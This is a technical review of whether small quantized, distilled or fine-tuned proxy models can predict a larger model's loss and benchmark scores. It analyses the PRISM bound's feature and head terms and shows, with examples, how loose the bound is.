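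Two models can assign nearly the same probabilities even though no linear map relates their features. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of models that put the same groups of texts, and the weight vectors of the tokens predicted to follow them, in different places in the feature space. As the weight vectors get longer, both models assign almost all the probability to the same token for each text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their probabilities shrinks towards zero, but their features stay as different as before.

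*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026) shows that similar logits guarantee features that are close to a linear match. A small KL divergence also gives a guarantee, but the bound includes a factor that grows as the smallest probability shrinks. For a vocabulary the size of Llama's, that factor is at least 71 million, which makes the KL guarantee useless in practice.

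This matters for distilled proxies because distillation usually trains the smaller model to reduce KL divergence. A distilled model could match its teacher's predictions closely and still have a large δ. In experiments on synthetic data and images, Nielsen and colleagues found that training on logits preserved the teacher's features better than training to reduce KL divergence.

Theory offers more support for rotations in the middle of a network. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that the features of intermediate layers can be nearly the same up to a rotation, reflection or shift. The closeness of the match depends on how much the remaining layers distort distances. However, the PRISM bound needs the features just before the head, and the known result allows those to differ by any invertible linear map.

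#### What experiments have found

In practice, a rotation often does better than theory guarantees. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a 2021 result on image networks trained from different random starting points, in which a rotation aligned the later layers as accurately as a general linear map. Murphy and Brostow (2026) report a similar result for language models from different families in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they computed the direction inside a model that most increases the chance of producing that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on some words, used it to transfer the directions for other words from the first model to the second, and steered the second model with them. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. However, this result concerns directions that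 influence the output, not the features that δ compares.

Similarity scores between unrelated models are also well above chance. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared five models with about a billion weights each, all from different developers and for different languages. The CKA between their last layers ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 on matched texts and averaged 0.18 on unmatched ones.

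Two models can have a high overall similarity score and still differ in the details. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) measured the distances between sentences in the feature spaces of 16 models and compared these distances between pairs of models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences in ordinary web text, but only about 0.10 over pairs of close neighbours. Two models may thus both separate chemistry questions from history questions but differ in which chemistry questions they place close together. On a benchmark that covers many subjects, a moderately high Ω between unrelated models could come mostly from this coarse agreement.

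*Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026; first released as *Characterizing Linear Alignment Across Language Models*) reports the most direct test of whether one model's features work with another's head. Gorbett and Jana used 4,000 examples to fit a linear map plus a constant shift from one model's final features to another's, then passed the mapped features to the second model's unchanged head. This is the hybrid model from the PRISM proof, except that the map can stretch the features. They tested it on 100 MMLU questions.

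| Features from | Head from | Accuracy of first model alone | Accuracy of second model alone | Accuracy of hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma3-270M | 70% | 22% | 68% |
| Gemma3-270M | Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 70% | 21% |
| Llama3-8B | Llama3.2-1B | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Llama3.2-1B | Llama3-8B | 42% | 58% | 36% |

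The hybrid's accuracy follows that of the model that supplies the features. With Qwen as the proxy and Gemma as the target, the hybrid scores 68%, close to the proxy's 70% and far from the target's 22%. A good linear fit therefore lets the target's head use the information in the proxy's features, but it doesn't show that the target's features contain the same information. This seriously limits its use for predicting the target's benchmark score.

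The individual figures are rough. With 100 questions, the standard error is up to 5 percentage points, and another experiment in the same paper gives 58% instead of 48% for Llama's features with Qwen's head. The fitted map between Qwen's 3,584 features and Llama's 4,096 also contributes to the results, because its 14.7 million weights are enough for it to act partly as a newly trained layer.

To test how much the map depends on the task, Gorbett and Jana fitted it on general text, such as Wikipedia articles and film reviews, instead of text from the task. They used embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search or classification. Accuracy at classifying news by topic was 71% to 86%, compared with 92% to 93% for classifiers using the target's own features. Accuracy at recognising types of questions was 58% to 66%, compared with 95% to 97%. Part of the relation between the models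 can therefore be learned from unrelated text, but much of it has to be learned from the task.

For free-form text, the quality of the hybrids depended strongly on how well the tokenizers matched. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the correlation between quality and the share of tokens that matched exactly was 0.90. For a few pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion weights, perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was about 26% worse, a rise in loss of 0.23 nats. Even in the successful pairs, the features matched only near the output. When Gorbett and Jana took the features from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through Qwen and Llama, the hybrids answered no MMLU questions correctly.

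#### Building a proxy that shares the features

Developers can build a small model that keeps the large one's coordinates, so that they don't have to search for a map between the two afterwards. Yue, Singla and colleagues (2025) did this in *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* to reduce the cost of connecting image models to language models. Their 37-billion-weight surrogate for Llama-70B keeps the first half of its 80 layers and the last one, and replaces most of the rest with a single trained layer. They trained an image encoder to work with the surrogate and then plugged it into the full model without further training. On POPE, which tests whether a model correctly says which objects are in a picture, the encoder scored 86.1% with the full model and 84.8% with the surrogate.

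An experiment by Yue and colleagues with a 3-billion-weight Llama shows how easily this compatibility breaks. When they kept the surrogate's early layers fixed, the encoder scored 70.4% on POPE with the surrogate and 80.1% with the full model. When they trained those layers too, the surrogate got better on most text benchmarks and the encoder's score with it rose to 84.4%, but the encoder's score with the full model fell to 22.3%, because training had moved the surrogate's internal coordinates away from the full model's.

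This compatibility concerns the early layers, where the image features enter, and Yue and colleagues did not measure δ at the final layer. The surrogate's benchmark scores were also not a reliable guide to the original's, despite the shared layers. On MMLU, the 37-billion-parameter surrogate scored 80.8% and Llama-70B scored 82.6%, but on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, they scored 70.4% and 86.9%.

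## The head part: differences in how features are read

The head discrepancy, γ, is √2 times the typical distance between the logits that the two heads compute from the proxy's features.

### From two heads to a limit in nats

Raising a wrong token's logit raises the loss at a rate equal to that token's probability. Raising the correct token's logit lowers the loss at a rate of one minus its probability. Together these rates form the gradient with respect to the logits, and its squared length is

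(1 − p_y)² + sum over wrong tokens of p_j².

Neither part can exceed 1, so the gradient's length is at most √2. It gets close to √2 only when the model puts nearly all its probability on a single wrong token.

In the three-token example, the hybrid's logits are 1.5, 1.2 and 0, and the proxy's are 1.65, 1.08 and 0. The Euclidean distance between them is 0.19, so the losses can differ by at most √2 × 0.19 = 0.27 nats, and they actually differ by 0.11 nats.

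For each token in the vocabulary, the difference between the two heads' logits is the dot product of the feature vector with the difference between the token's two weight vectors. This allows Lin and Sun to write γ in terms of the heads and a summary of the features:

γ = √2 × √(sum over the vocabulary of d_jᵀ Σ d_j).

Here d_j is token j's weight vector in the target's head, after alignment, minus its weight vector in the proxy's head. Σ is the covariance of the proxy's features, a table whose entry in row i and column k is the average of the i-th feature times the k-th. (Strictly, it is an uncentered covariance, because the calculation does not subtract the average features first.)

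The covariance gives more weight to directions in which the features are large. Suppose the proxy's feature vectors on two questions are (2, 2) and (4, 4), and the heads differ only in the weights for one token. The target's weights for that token are (1, 0), which give logits of 2 and 4.

- If the proxy's weights are (2, −1), the logits are still 2 and 4. The heads differ by (1, −1), a direction at right angles to all the data, and γ is zero.
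- If the proxy's weights are (2, 1), the logits are 6 and 12. The heads differ by (1, 1), and γ is 8.9 nats.

The two changes to the weights are equally large, so an unweighted comparison of the heads would give the same result for both. But the zero for the first change holds only for this reference set. A new question with the feature vector (3, 1) would give a nonzero difference.

### Which copies have a head term

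If the alignment map is the identity, γ is exactly zero whenever the two heads are the same. This is true of LoRA fine-tuning with a frozen head, and of quantization that leaves the head unchanged, as many popular tools do. In *ARCHead*, Kocabay, Akkuş and Yüksel (2026) inspected copies of Qwen3-8B-Base made with two of these tools, AWQ and bitsandbytes, and found the head still at 16 bits, taking up 1.18 GB. This is easy to miss. *Compress and Forget* (2026), a study of how quantization affects recall, had already run its 4-bit experiments when a reviewer asked how much of the damage came from the head. None of it did, because bitsandbytes had not quantized the head.

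Of the methods Lin and Sun tested, only quantization in GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp, also compresses the head. The next table shows their SQuAD results for copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, all but the last of which are GGUF files.

| Copy | δ (nats) | γ (nats) | γ as share of bound | Measured risk gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 12.5 | 24.5 | 66% | 0.005 |
| 6-bit (Q6_K) | 26.8 | 77.4 | 74% | 0.021 |
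| 5-bit | 40.4 | 77.3 | 66% | 0.028 |
| 4-bit | 66.7 | 77.8 | 54% | 0.117 |
| 3-bit | 142.6 | 77.2 | 35% | 0.280 |
| 2-bit | 236.3 | 79.7 | 25% | 0.857 |
| 8-bit, bitsandbytes (INT8) | 42.1 | 0 | 0% | 0.012 |

γ barely changes from 6 bits to 2, probably because these files all store the head at about the same precision and save their space elsewhere. It makes up most of the bound for the milder copies only because δ is small there. For Llama-3.1-8B, δ is the larger part at every bit-width. The 6-bit Llama copy has a γ of only 18.6 on SQuAD, partly because Llama's feature vectors are less than half as long as Qwen's.

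For rounding errors, the covariance weighting seems to make little difference. Dividing γ by the typical length of the feature vectors gives 0.26 for the 6-bit Qwen copy on all five benchmarks. One would expect this if the errors are scattered evenly over all directions, because they would then affect every benchmark's features.

### How the alignment map moves the difference

The alignment map W appears in both parts of the bound, and the rotation that minimizes δ (the Procrustes solution) can make the head term nonzero even when the two models have identical heads. Suppose the target and the proxy share the head from the three-token example, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The target's feature vector is (2, 1) and the proxy's is (1, 2).

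| Alignment map | δ (nats) | γ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2 | 0 |
| Swap the two coordinates | 0 | 2 |

The swap makes the features match perfectly, but the hybrid's logits are 2, 1 and 0, while the proxy's are 1, 2 and 0. This difference now counts towards γ. The bound is 2 nats either way. Someone who looked only at the second row would wrongly attribute the difference to the head, which has not changed.

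With a real vocabulary, the exchange can be much worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, a one-unit shift in the feature vectors adds at most 2.61 nats to δ. If the alignment map causes the same shift, it can add up to 133.8 nats to γ, because γ lacks the tighter constant that Lin and Sun derived for δ. This is one reason their default alignment map is the identity.

The identity is the wrong choice of W if a quantization method rotates those coordinates. *SpectrumQuant* (2026) describes a method that rotates the model's internal features and builds the inverse rotation into the head, which leaves the output unchanged. If a rotation left Llama's features at right angles to the originals on average, δ under the identity would be about 513 nats and γ would also be large, even though the risk gap would be zero. Using the matching rotation as W would make both terms zero.

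No formula gives the W that minimizes δ + γ. The exact solution to the ordinary Procrustes problem relies on the fact that rotations preserve lengths, but in γ, W sits between the covariance and the target's head, so the size of the product changes with W. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses a related method to compress models and has to solve this weighted version of the problem by numerical search.

A numerical search would also move differences between δ and γ wherever that lowered the total, as the swap did above, so we couldn't tell from either number which part of the model had changed. Lin and Sun leave to future work the hardest case, in which training has both rotated the features and altered the head.

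### Does a large γ mean that the head is at fault?

Lin and Sun use the 6-bit Qwen copy on SQuAD as their example of a problem in the head. Its backbone is nearly intact (Ω = 0.9997), but its bound is 104.3 nats, 2.5 times that of the INT8 copy. The INT8 copy has the larger δ, so the whole excess comes from quantizing the head.

That explains the bound, but it may not explain the loss. The measured gap is 40 times larger for the 2-bit copy than for the 6-bit copy, while γ is almost the same, so nearly all of the increase must come from the backbone. The comparison with INT8 also varies by benchmark. The 6-bit copy has the larger gap on SQuAD and TriviaQA, but the INT8 copy, whose head is unchanged, has the larger gap on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. On ARC, the gap is 0.063 nats for the INT8 copy and 0.005 nats for the 6-bit copy.

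γ is large mainly because it adds up squared errors over the whole vocabulary. A γ of 77.4 spread over 151,936 tokens means that a typical logit has moved by 0.14. Most of those tokens have almost no probability, so errors in their logits hardly affect the loss, but γ counts them as much as errors in the likely tokens. Unlike K_feat, it even counts a shift of all logits by the same amount. (Subtracting the average of the d_j from each of them would remove such shifts, and the theorem would still hold.)

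#### Changing only the head

Kocabay and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they quantized the head of the same Qwen model and left its backbone at 16 bits. The features are then identical, δ is zero, and any change in loss is due to the head. They measured the loss on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. The values of γ below follow from their squared logit errors, assuming that these are sums over the vocabulary. (If they were averages, the typical logit in the 4-bit head would be off by 328.)

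| Head | γ (nats) | Rise in loss (nats) | Same top token as original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 38 | 0.017 | 98% |
| ARCHead | 120 | 0.007 | 93% |
| 4-bit with a low-rank part | 454 | 0.191 | 76% |
| 4-bit | 464 | 0.140 | 77% |

The two heads with a γ above 450 raise the loss by more than 0.1 nats, while the other two raise it by less than 0.02. Within each pair, though, the head with the smaller γ raises the loss more. The result for the 8-bit head is odd, since its predictions stay closer to the original head's than ARCHead's do on every measure. One possible reason is that γ measures only how far the logits move, and a move can make the correct token more or less likely.

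The 6-bit copy's γ of 77 lies between those of the first two heads. If SQuAD behaves like Wikipedia text, the copy's head might add around 0.01 or 0.02 nats, which would be much of the measured gap of 0.021. So the diagnosis could be right in this case, but γ being 74% of the bound is not evidence for it.

Other models tolerate a compressed head better. The same plain 4-bit quantization raised perplexity by 15% in Qwen, 5% in VibeThinker-3B and only 1.3% in Gemma-4-E4B. *Compress and Forget* also added a quantized head to models whose backbones were already at 4 bits, then tested whether they could recall the latest of several values given for the same item. Accuracy fell from 68.3% to 68.0% for a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and from 37.4% to 37.3% for a Mistral model, and stayed at 54.0% for Phi-3.5-mini. By contrast, *FlashHead* (2026), which proposes a faster replacement for the usual head,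 reports that quantizing heads often reduces accuracy and that developers therefore usually avoid it. Both findings may well be right, given how much the three models of Kocabay and colleagues differ.

#### Measuring the hybrid instead

Computing the hybrid's actual loss is a more direct way to find the fault. Calculating γ already requires the proxy's features and the target's head, so this takes one more matrix multiplication and no further run of either backbone. The target's loss minus the hybrid's is the effect of the features, and the hybrid's loss minus the proxy's is the effect of the head. Unlike δ and γ, these differences have signs, and they add up exactly to the change in loss.

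The result depends somewhat on which part one swaps first. In the original three-token example, swapping the features first changes the loss by +0.267 nats, and then swapping the head changes it by −0.111. Swapping the head first gives −0.083 for the head and +0.239 for the features. If the two orders give very different values, the change in loss depends on how the parts interact, and it makes little sense to assign it to one of them.

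Some models also have no separate head. In Gemma-3, according to *A Method for Layer Bit-Width Allocation in LLM Quantization via Performance Maximization* (2026), the head is the same table of weights that turns input tokens into vectors at the start of the backbone. Quantizing this table changes both the features and how the model reads them, so it adds to both δ and γ.

### Proposed remedies

Lin and Sun suggest a different repair for each part of the bound:

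- For scale, they point to outliers, a few features with very large values. Developers can rescale these features or store them at higher precision.
- For shape, they recommend more bits for the layers that cause the distortion or, during fine-tuning, the penalty on 1 − Ω.
- For the head, they recommend quantizing it more gently or not at all. The second option makes γ zero.

They tested only the fine-tuning penalty, so their paper contains no evidence that leaving the head unquantized reduces the loss. Doing so would cut the bound for the 6-bit Qwen copy from 104.3 to 26.8 nats, but the loss could improve by only about 0.02 nats unless the errors in the head and the backbone currently offset each other. The option is easy to try because the program that makes GGUF files has a switch for it. According to the manual page for Debian's *llama-quantize*, using it increases the model's size but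 "may also increase quality". For Qwen3-8B, a 16-bit head takes up about 0.8 GB more than a 6-bit one.

The results of Kocabay and colleagues support the gentler option, at least for heads at around 4 bits. ARCHead adds a small correction to a compressed head, fitted to reduce a weighted logit error that is much like γ but puts even more weight on the directions in which the features are largest. Compressing the head raised Qwen's loss by 0.126 nats without the correction and by 0.007 with it, and the corrected head still took up only about a quarter of its original space. The corrected head added nearly the same loss when the backbone was also at 4 bits: 0.006 nats with AWQ and 0.007 with bitsandbytes. In this model, then, damage from the head and the backbone roughly adds up, and a developer can repair one without changing the other.

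## How far the bound lies above the measured gap

The PRISM bound is much too loose to estimate the risk gap. In the 360 comparisons by Lin and Sun, the gap never exceeded the bound, but the bound was usually hundreds or thousands of times larger. The next table shows this for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. The first row is for the same model converted from one 16-bit number format to another.

| Copy | Bound (nats) | Measured gap (nats) | Bound divided by gap |
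|---|---|---|---|
| Other 16-bit format | 6.1 | 0.0017 | 3,600 |
| 8-bit, GGUF | 23.0 | 0.0002 | 115,000 |
| 8-bit, bitsandbytes | 56.2 | 0.0265 | 2,100 |
| 4-bit, GGUF | 98.1 | 0.0356 | 2,800 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 136.7 | 0.1422 | 960 |
| 2-bit, GGUF | 267.7 | 0.3658 | 730 |

A model that gave each of Llama's 128,256 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln 128,256, or 11.8 nats. If the target's loss is 1 nat, the gap between it and a proxy that guesses uniformly is 10.8 nats. Every bound in the table except the first is larger than that, so those bounds can't rule out such a proxy. Even the first row's bound of 6.1 nats would allow the typical probability of the correct answer to fall by a factor of about 440.

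No realistic quantization would make the bound small enough to be useful. For Llama, a bound of 0.1 nats requires a typical distance of 0.04 between the two models' features, which is 0.03% of the typical length of a feature vector. Just switching from one 16-bit format to another moves the features by 2.3.

The bound is somewhat tighter for other models. Among the quantized copies in Lin and Sun's tables, the smallest ratio of bound to gap is 188, for a 2-bit copy of Ministral-3-8B on ARC. A few GSM8K results for their fine-tuned models look far tighter. In one of them, the bound is 0.126 nats and the gap is 0.013, a ratio of 10. The small bound is probably a rounding error, because it would require Ω to equal 1 to seven decimal places on GSM8K, while the same model's Ω is between 0.969 and 0.996 on the other four benchmarks. Excluding GSM8K, the smallest ratio for a fine-tuned model is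 about 100.

### Testing the target directly

Since the bound requires running the target anyway, the fair comparison is with a direct test on the same questions. Suppose the target answers n randomly drawn questions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, says that the chance of its accuracy being off by t or more is at most 2 × e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% and solving for t with 512 questions gives

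t = sqrt(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 512)) = sqrt(3.69 / 1,024) = 0.060.

A target that gets 70% of the questions right therefore has a true accuracy between 64% and 76%, with 95% confidence. Calculating this interval requires no access to the target's features or weights. On a multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU, it also requires no extra run, because the pass that produces the features also produces the probabilities of the answer options. On GSM8K, however, the target also has to write out its solutions.

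One can compare the target with a proxy by asking both the same questions. The difference between their scores on each question is then −1, 0 or 1, so the guaranteed margin doubles to 12 points, which is still far more informative than a limit of 98 nats.

### Where the slack comes from

Three steps in the proof make δ larger than the change in loss that it limits. (For copies with a quantized head, errors on unlikely tokens inflate γ as well.)

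The proof first applies the maximum rate, K_feat, to every token. For a given token, the loss can't change faster than K_feat times the total probability of the wrong tokens. If Llama gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the loss changes by at most 0.026 nats per unit of distance at that point, but the proof uses 2.61. Lin and Sun point out that the true rate is close to zero wherever a model is confident and correct.

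The direction of the movement also matters, because the features reach the full rate only if they move exactly along the line between two particular weight vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one, with a typical cosine of 1/64. Quantization errors are not random, but if their direction were unrelated to the gradient, this alone would make δ about 64 times too large.

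The proof then averages the sizes of the changes and ignores their signs, although a rise in loss on one token can cancel a fall on another. In the three-token example, suppose that on many questions the target's features are (2, 1) and the proxy's are (1.5, 1.2), and that across these questions each token is correct as often as the target predicts.

| Correct token | Share of questions | Change in loss (nats) |
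|---|---|---|
| First | 66.5% | +0.267 |
| Second | 24.5% | −0.433 |
| Third | 9.0% | −0.233 |

The mean absolute change is 0.305 nats, while the mean signed change is 0.051 nats. The upper bound calculated from K_feat and the distance is 0.76 nats.

This cancellation is systematic because the gradient averages to zero over the possible correct tokens if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. A small movement of the features then changes the average loss very little, by an amount that grows with the square of the distance. Since δ grows only in proportion to the distance, the bound is loosest for the copies that have changed least, as Lin and Sun note. Some of their measurements fit this well. Between the 4-bit and the 2-bit GGUF copies of Llama, δ on MMLU grows by a factor of 3.1 and the gap by a factor of 10.3, close to the square of 3.1. The fit is worse for copies that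 changed less, whose gaps may be too small to measure reliably.

Finally, the proof replaces the mean distance with the root mean square, which is larger whenever the distances vary. If nine tokens' features move by 1 and a tenth token's by 10, the mean is 1.9 and the root mean square is 3.3. This step inflates the bound the least. For the 2-bit copy of Llama on MMLU, the root mean square distance is 94.9. If no feature vector is much longer than is typical, no distance can exceed about 283, so the mean must be at least about 32. The step then inflates the bound by a factor of about three at most, out of a total factor of 730.

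One could tighten the bound by using each token's own gradient in place of K_feat, but this requires the correct answers, and with those one could compute the gap directly.

### Feature drift and damage

Larger movements of the features don't always mean more damage, which makes a loose bound less useful. Lin and Sun fine-tuned Llama once on TruthfulQA and once on BBQ, then tested both versions on SQuAD. The features had moved by almost the same amount, with bounds of 143 and 137 nats, but the measured gaps were 1.34 and 0.26 nats.

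The other result is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, also on SQuAD. Its 2-bit copy has a bound of 233 nats and a gap of 0.014, while its 4-bit copy has a bound of 97 and a gap of 0.132. The smaller gap doesn't mean the 2-bit copy is better, since on TriviaQA its gap is 1.10 nats, compared with 0.17 for the 4-bit copy. The gap is a difference between two averages, so a copy that gets worse on some answers and better on others can have a gap near zero. The features may then reflect the damage more accurately than the gap does.

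#### Training with a penalty on drift

If drift causes damage, preventing drift during training should reduce the damage. The penalty on 1 − Ω tests this. The best of the five penalty strengths that Lin and Sun tried cut the mean gap from 0.843 to 0.681 nats for Llama fine-tuned on TruthfulQA. Twelve further runs with other samples of 8 to 32 reference texts all ended between 0.666 and 0.716 nats, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of texts.

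They also compared the penalty with other ways of limiting what a model forgets, using three runs of each. Replay trains on the reference texts as ordinary data. L2-SP penalises changes to the weights, and EWC does so most heavily for the weights that matter most to the original model. Layer freezing fine-tunes only the top 16 layers.

| Method | Mean gap on test benchmarks (nats) | Loss on TruthfulQA (nats) |
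|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.815 | 0.950 |
| Replay | 0.771 | 0.899 |
| L2-SP | 0.763 | 0.901 |
| EWC | 0.751 | 0.905 |
| Penalty on 1 − Ω | 0.680 | 0.872 |
| Layer freezing | 0.404 | 0.924 |

Lin and Sun set layer freezing aside because it learned the new task less well than the penalised model, but it learned the task better than the model with no protection and had half the gap. The penalty is a good way to limit forgetting, though layer freezing is much simpler and can preserve more of the original model's performance, with somewhat worse performance on the new task.

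The results for Llama fine-tuned on BBQ are a problem for the idea that less drift means less damage.

| Benchmark | Ω without penalty | Ω with penalty | Gap without penalty (nats) | Gap with penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.880 | 0.976 | 0.078 | 0.154 |
| MMLU | 0.874 | 0.976 | 0.353 | 0.500 |
| SQuAD | 0.928 | 0.969 | 0.261 | 0.290 |
| TriviaQA | 0.978 | 0.996 | 0.144 | 0.017 |
| GSM8K | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.061 | 0.013 |
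| Mean | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.179 | 0.195 |

The penalty changed the features as intended and more than halved the bound on ARC and MMLU, but the gap on those two benchmarks grew by 98% and 41%. Lin and Sun explain that drift there had caused little forgetting, so the penalty had little to repair. This might explain why the gap did not shrink, but not why it grew, and MMLU's gap of 0.353 nats was already the largest of the five before the penalty was applied. The change in the mean gap is small enough to be noise. The increases on ARC and MMLU look too large to be noise, although they come from a single run.

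All of this is consistent with the theorem, because lowering an upper limit need not lower the quantity it bounds. But given the experiment, a developer can't assume that a fine-tuning method is safer just because it keeps Ω high.

#### Whole copies and single blocks

Two quantization studies from 2026 use the word "drift" for different things, and their results seem to disagree sharply. *RDQ* (Singh, 2026) reports a nearly perfect correlation between drift and loss, while *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (Kim and Kratsios, 2026) reports a correlation that turns negative in larger models.

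Singh measures drift in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The drift at each layer is the KL divergence between the quantized model's distribution of these numbers and the original's, and total drift is the sum over all layers. The comparison covers LLaMA-3-8B at 16 bits and copies made with six quantization methods at 3 and 4 bits. Total drift and log-perplexity, which is the loss in nats, had a Pearson correlation of 0.999. Given the perplexities in the paper, this correlation would be enough to predict each copy's loss from its drift to within about 0.014 nats.

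This figure may be unreliable. The paper gives a perplexity of exactly 10.310 for one variant of its method on two different models, which looks like a copying error. It also derives an upper limit on perplexity from drift, but its own measurements exceed that limit. At 3 bits, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.36, while the formula allows at most 1.06. Singh attributes this to the formula's assumption that the residual stream follows a normal distribution, which failed a statistical test in 27 of 32 layers. So even if drift and loss rise together in these copies, the formula can't guarantee a limit on the loss. PRISM doesn't assume a normal distribution, which is part of the reason its bound holds and is so loose.

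Kim and Kratsios quantize one block of layers at a time to 4 bits, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and record two scores on a small sample of text. Drift is the shift in the model's next-token probabilities, and damage is the rise in next-token loss. They then check how closely each score's ranking of the blocks matches the ranking by rise in loss on 131,072 tokens of other text.

| Model | Spearman correlation for drift | Spearman correlation for damage |
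|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.09 | 0.92 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.45 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-12B | −0.221 | 0.973 |

The researchers saw the reversal in the smaller models, then registered their predictions for the 12-billion-weight model before running it, and the predictions held. The high figures for damage are unsurprising, since the score is the same quantity measured on different text. The negative figures for drift are the important ones, because they mean that in the larger models the blocks that changed the output most tended to do less harm.

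For example, suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.25 each. Quantizing block A changes these to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and quantizing block B changes them to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The KL divergence from the original is 0.255 nats for A and 0.020 for B. But A only moves probability between wrong tokens, so the loss stays the same, while B raises it by 0.22 nats.

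Kim and Kratsios prove an exact formula for the difference between damage and drift when drift is the KL divergence from the original probabilities to the new ones:

damage − drift = average of [sum over tokens of (q − p) × ln(p / p′)].

Here p is the original model's probability for a token, p′ is the quantized model's, and q is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. If the original model's probabilities match the true frequencies, the right-hand side averages to zero and drift equals damage. The same cancellation makes the PRISM bound loose. Drift is a misleading measure of damage when quantization changes the probabilities in a way that is related to the original model's mistakes. The score in their experiments averages the KL divergence in both directions, and they show that this version can also put blocks in the wrong order.

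One of their experiments helps reconcile the two studies. They stored 16 of Pythia-6.9B's 32 blocks at 8 bits and the other 16 at 4 bits, and tried several ways of choosing the 8-bit blocks. The model's perplexity at full precision is 10.56.

| How they chose the 8-bit blocks | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Highest damage when quantized alone | 11.97 |
| Lowest drift of the whole model, one block at a time | 12.09 |
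| At random | 14.24 |
| Highest drift when quantized alone | 15.37 |

Drift did worse than chance when measured on isolated blocks, but nearly as well as damage when measured on the whole partly quantized model after each choice. Singh also compares whole models, whose perplexities range from 5.6 to 16.5, so they are much easier to tell apart than single blocks. PRISM compares whole models too, so the negative correlations are not direct evidence against it, but they are evidence against using drift to find which layers need more bits, as Lin and Sun suggest for repairing changes in shape. Measuring the rise in loss from each block is a safer way to choose.

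Even for whole models, drift is a coarse signal. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Quantize by Drift*, studied embedding models, where drift is the change in direction of the final vectors. Across many plans for distributing bits within a model, lower drift correlated with better search results, but the correlation was much weaker among the best quarter of plans. They then used drift to distribute bits in three held-out models. At a budget of about 3 bits per weight, these models scored 0.85 to 1.01 points lower than with 3 bits everywhere. At a tighter budget, one model's search score was 28.8 with the drift-based plan but 5.3 with uniform quantization.

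## From a difference in loss to a difference in benchmark score

Even the exact risk gap would not be enough to calculate the difference between two models' benchmark scores. On a question with two options, a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.70 adds 0.25 nats to the loss, but the model still picks the right answer. If the fall from 0.51 to 0.49 described earlier happened on every question, accuracy would drop from 100% to zero with a risk gap of only 0.04 nats.

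A model's risk (its average loss), unlike the gap between two models' losses, limits how many questions it can get wrong. A model that gives the right option more than half of the probability will choose it, so every wrong answer has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The share of wrong answers is therefore at most the risk divided by 0.69. If a proxy has a risk of 0.20 nats and the target's risk is at most 0.04 nats higher, the target gets at least 65% of the questions right. This guarantee is weak even though the gap is tiny, and the PRISM bound of 98 nats for the 4-bit GGUF copy of Llama-3.1-8B is too large to guarantee anything.

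### Answers that flip while accuracy stays level

A flip is a question on which two models give different answers. Some flips turn a right answer into a wrong one, some do the reverse, and some replace one wrong answer with another. Accuracy reflects only the balance of the first two:

change in accuracy = (answers that became right − answers that became wrong) / number of questions.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) counts all three kinds for two Cloudflare models that choose one option from a fixed list. It compares quantized copies with the 16-bit originals on 31,275 questions from twelve public datasets. NVFP4 in the table is a 4-bit number format from Nvidia.

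| Model and copy | Flips | Became wrong | Became right | Wrong both times | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, 8-bit GGUF | 183 | 83 | 82 | 18 | 0.00 |
| 9B, 4-bit GGUF | 1,108 | 527 | 413 | 168 | −0.36 |
| 9B, NVFP4 | 1,426 | 769 | 472 | 185 | −0.95 |
| 27B, 8-bit GGUF | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −0.07 |
| 27B, 4-bit GGUF | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −0.02 |
| 27B, NVFP4 | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −0.65 |

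The 4-bit GGUF copy of the 27B model changed one answer in 31, and its accuracy fell by six questions. Judged by accuracy alone, it looks slightly better than the 8-bit copy, which changed about a quarter as many answers. (Both changes in accuracy are small enough to be chance.)

Quantization did not cause all of these flips. Most of the comparisons also involve a change of inference engine, the program that runs the model, and that change alone flipped about 155 of the 27B model's answers. On a subset of 2,400 questions, restarting the server with identical settings flipped up to 22 answers of the 27B model's NVFP4 copy, while quantizing to that format flipped 136. Flips from other causes matter more for 8-bit copies. The 8-bit GGUF copy of the 27B model flipped 25 answers on the subset and a change of engine flipped 16, a difference that could be due to chance.

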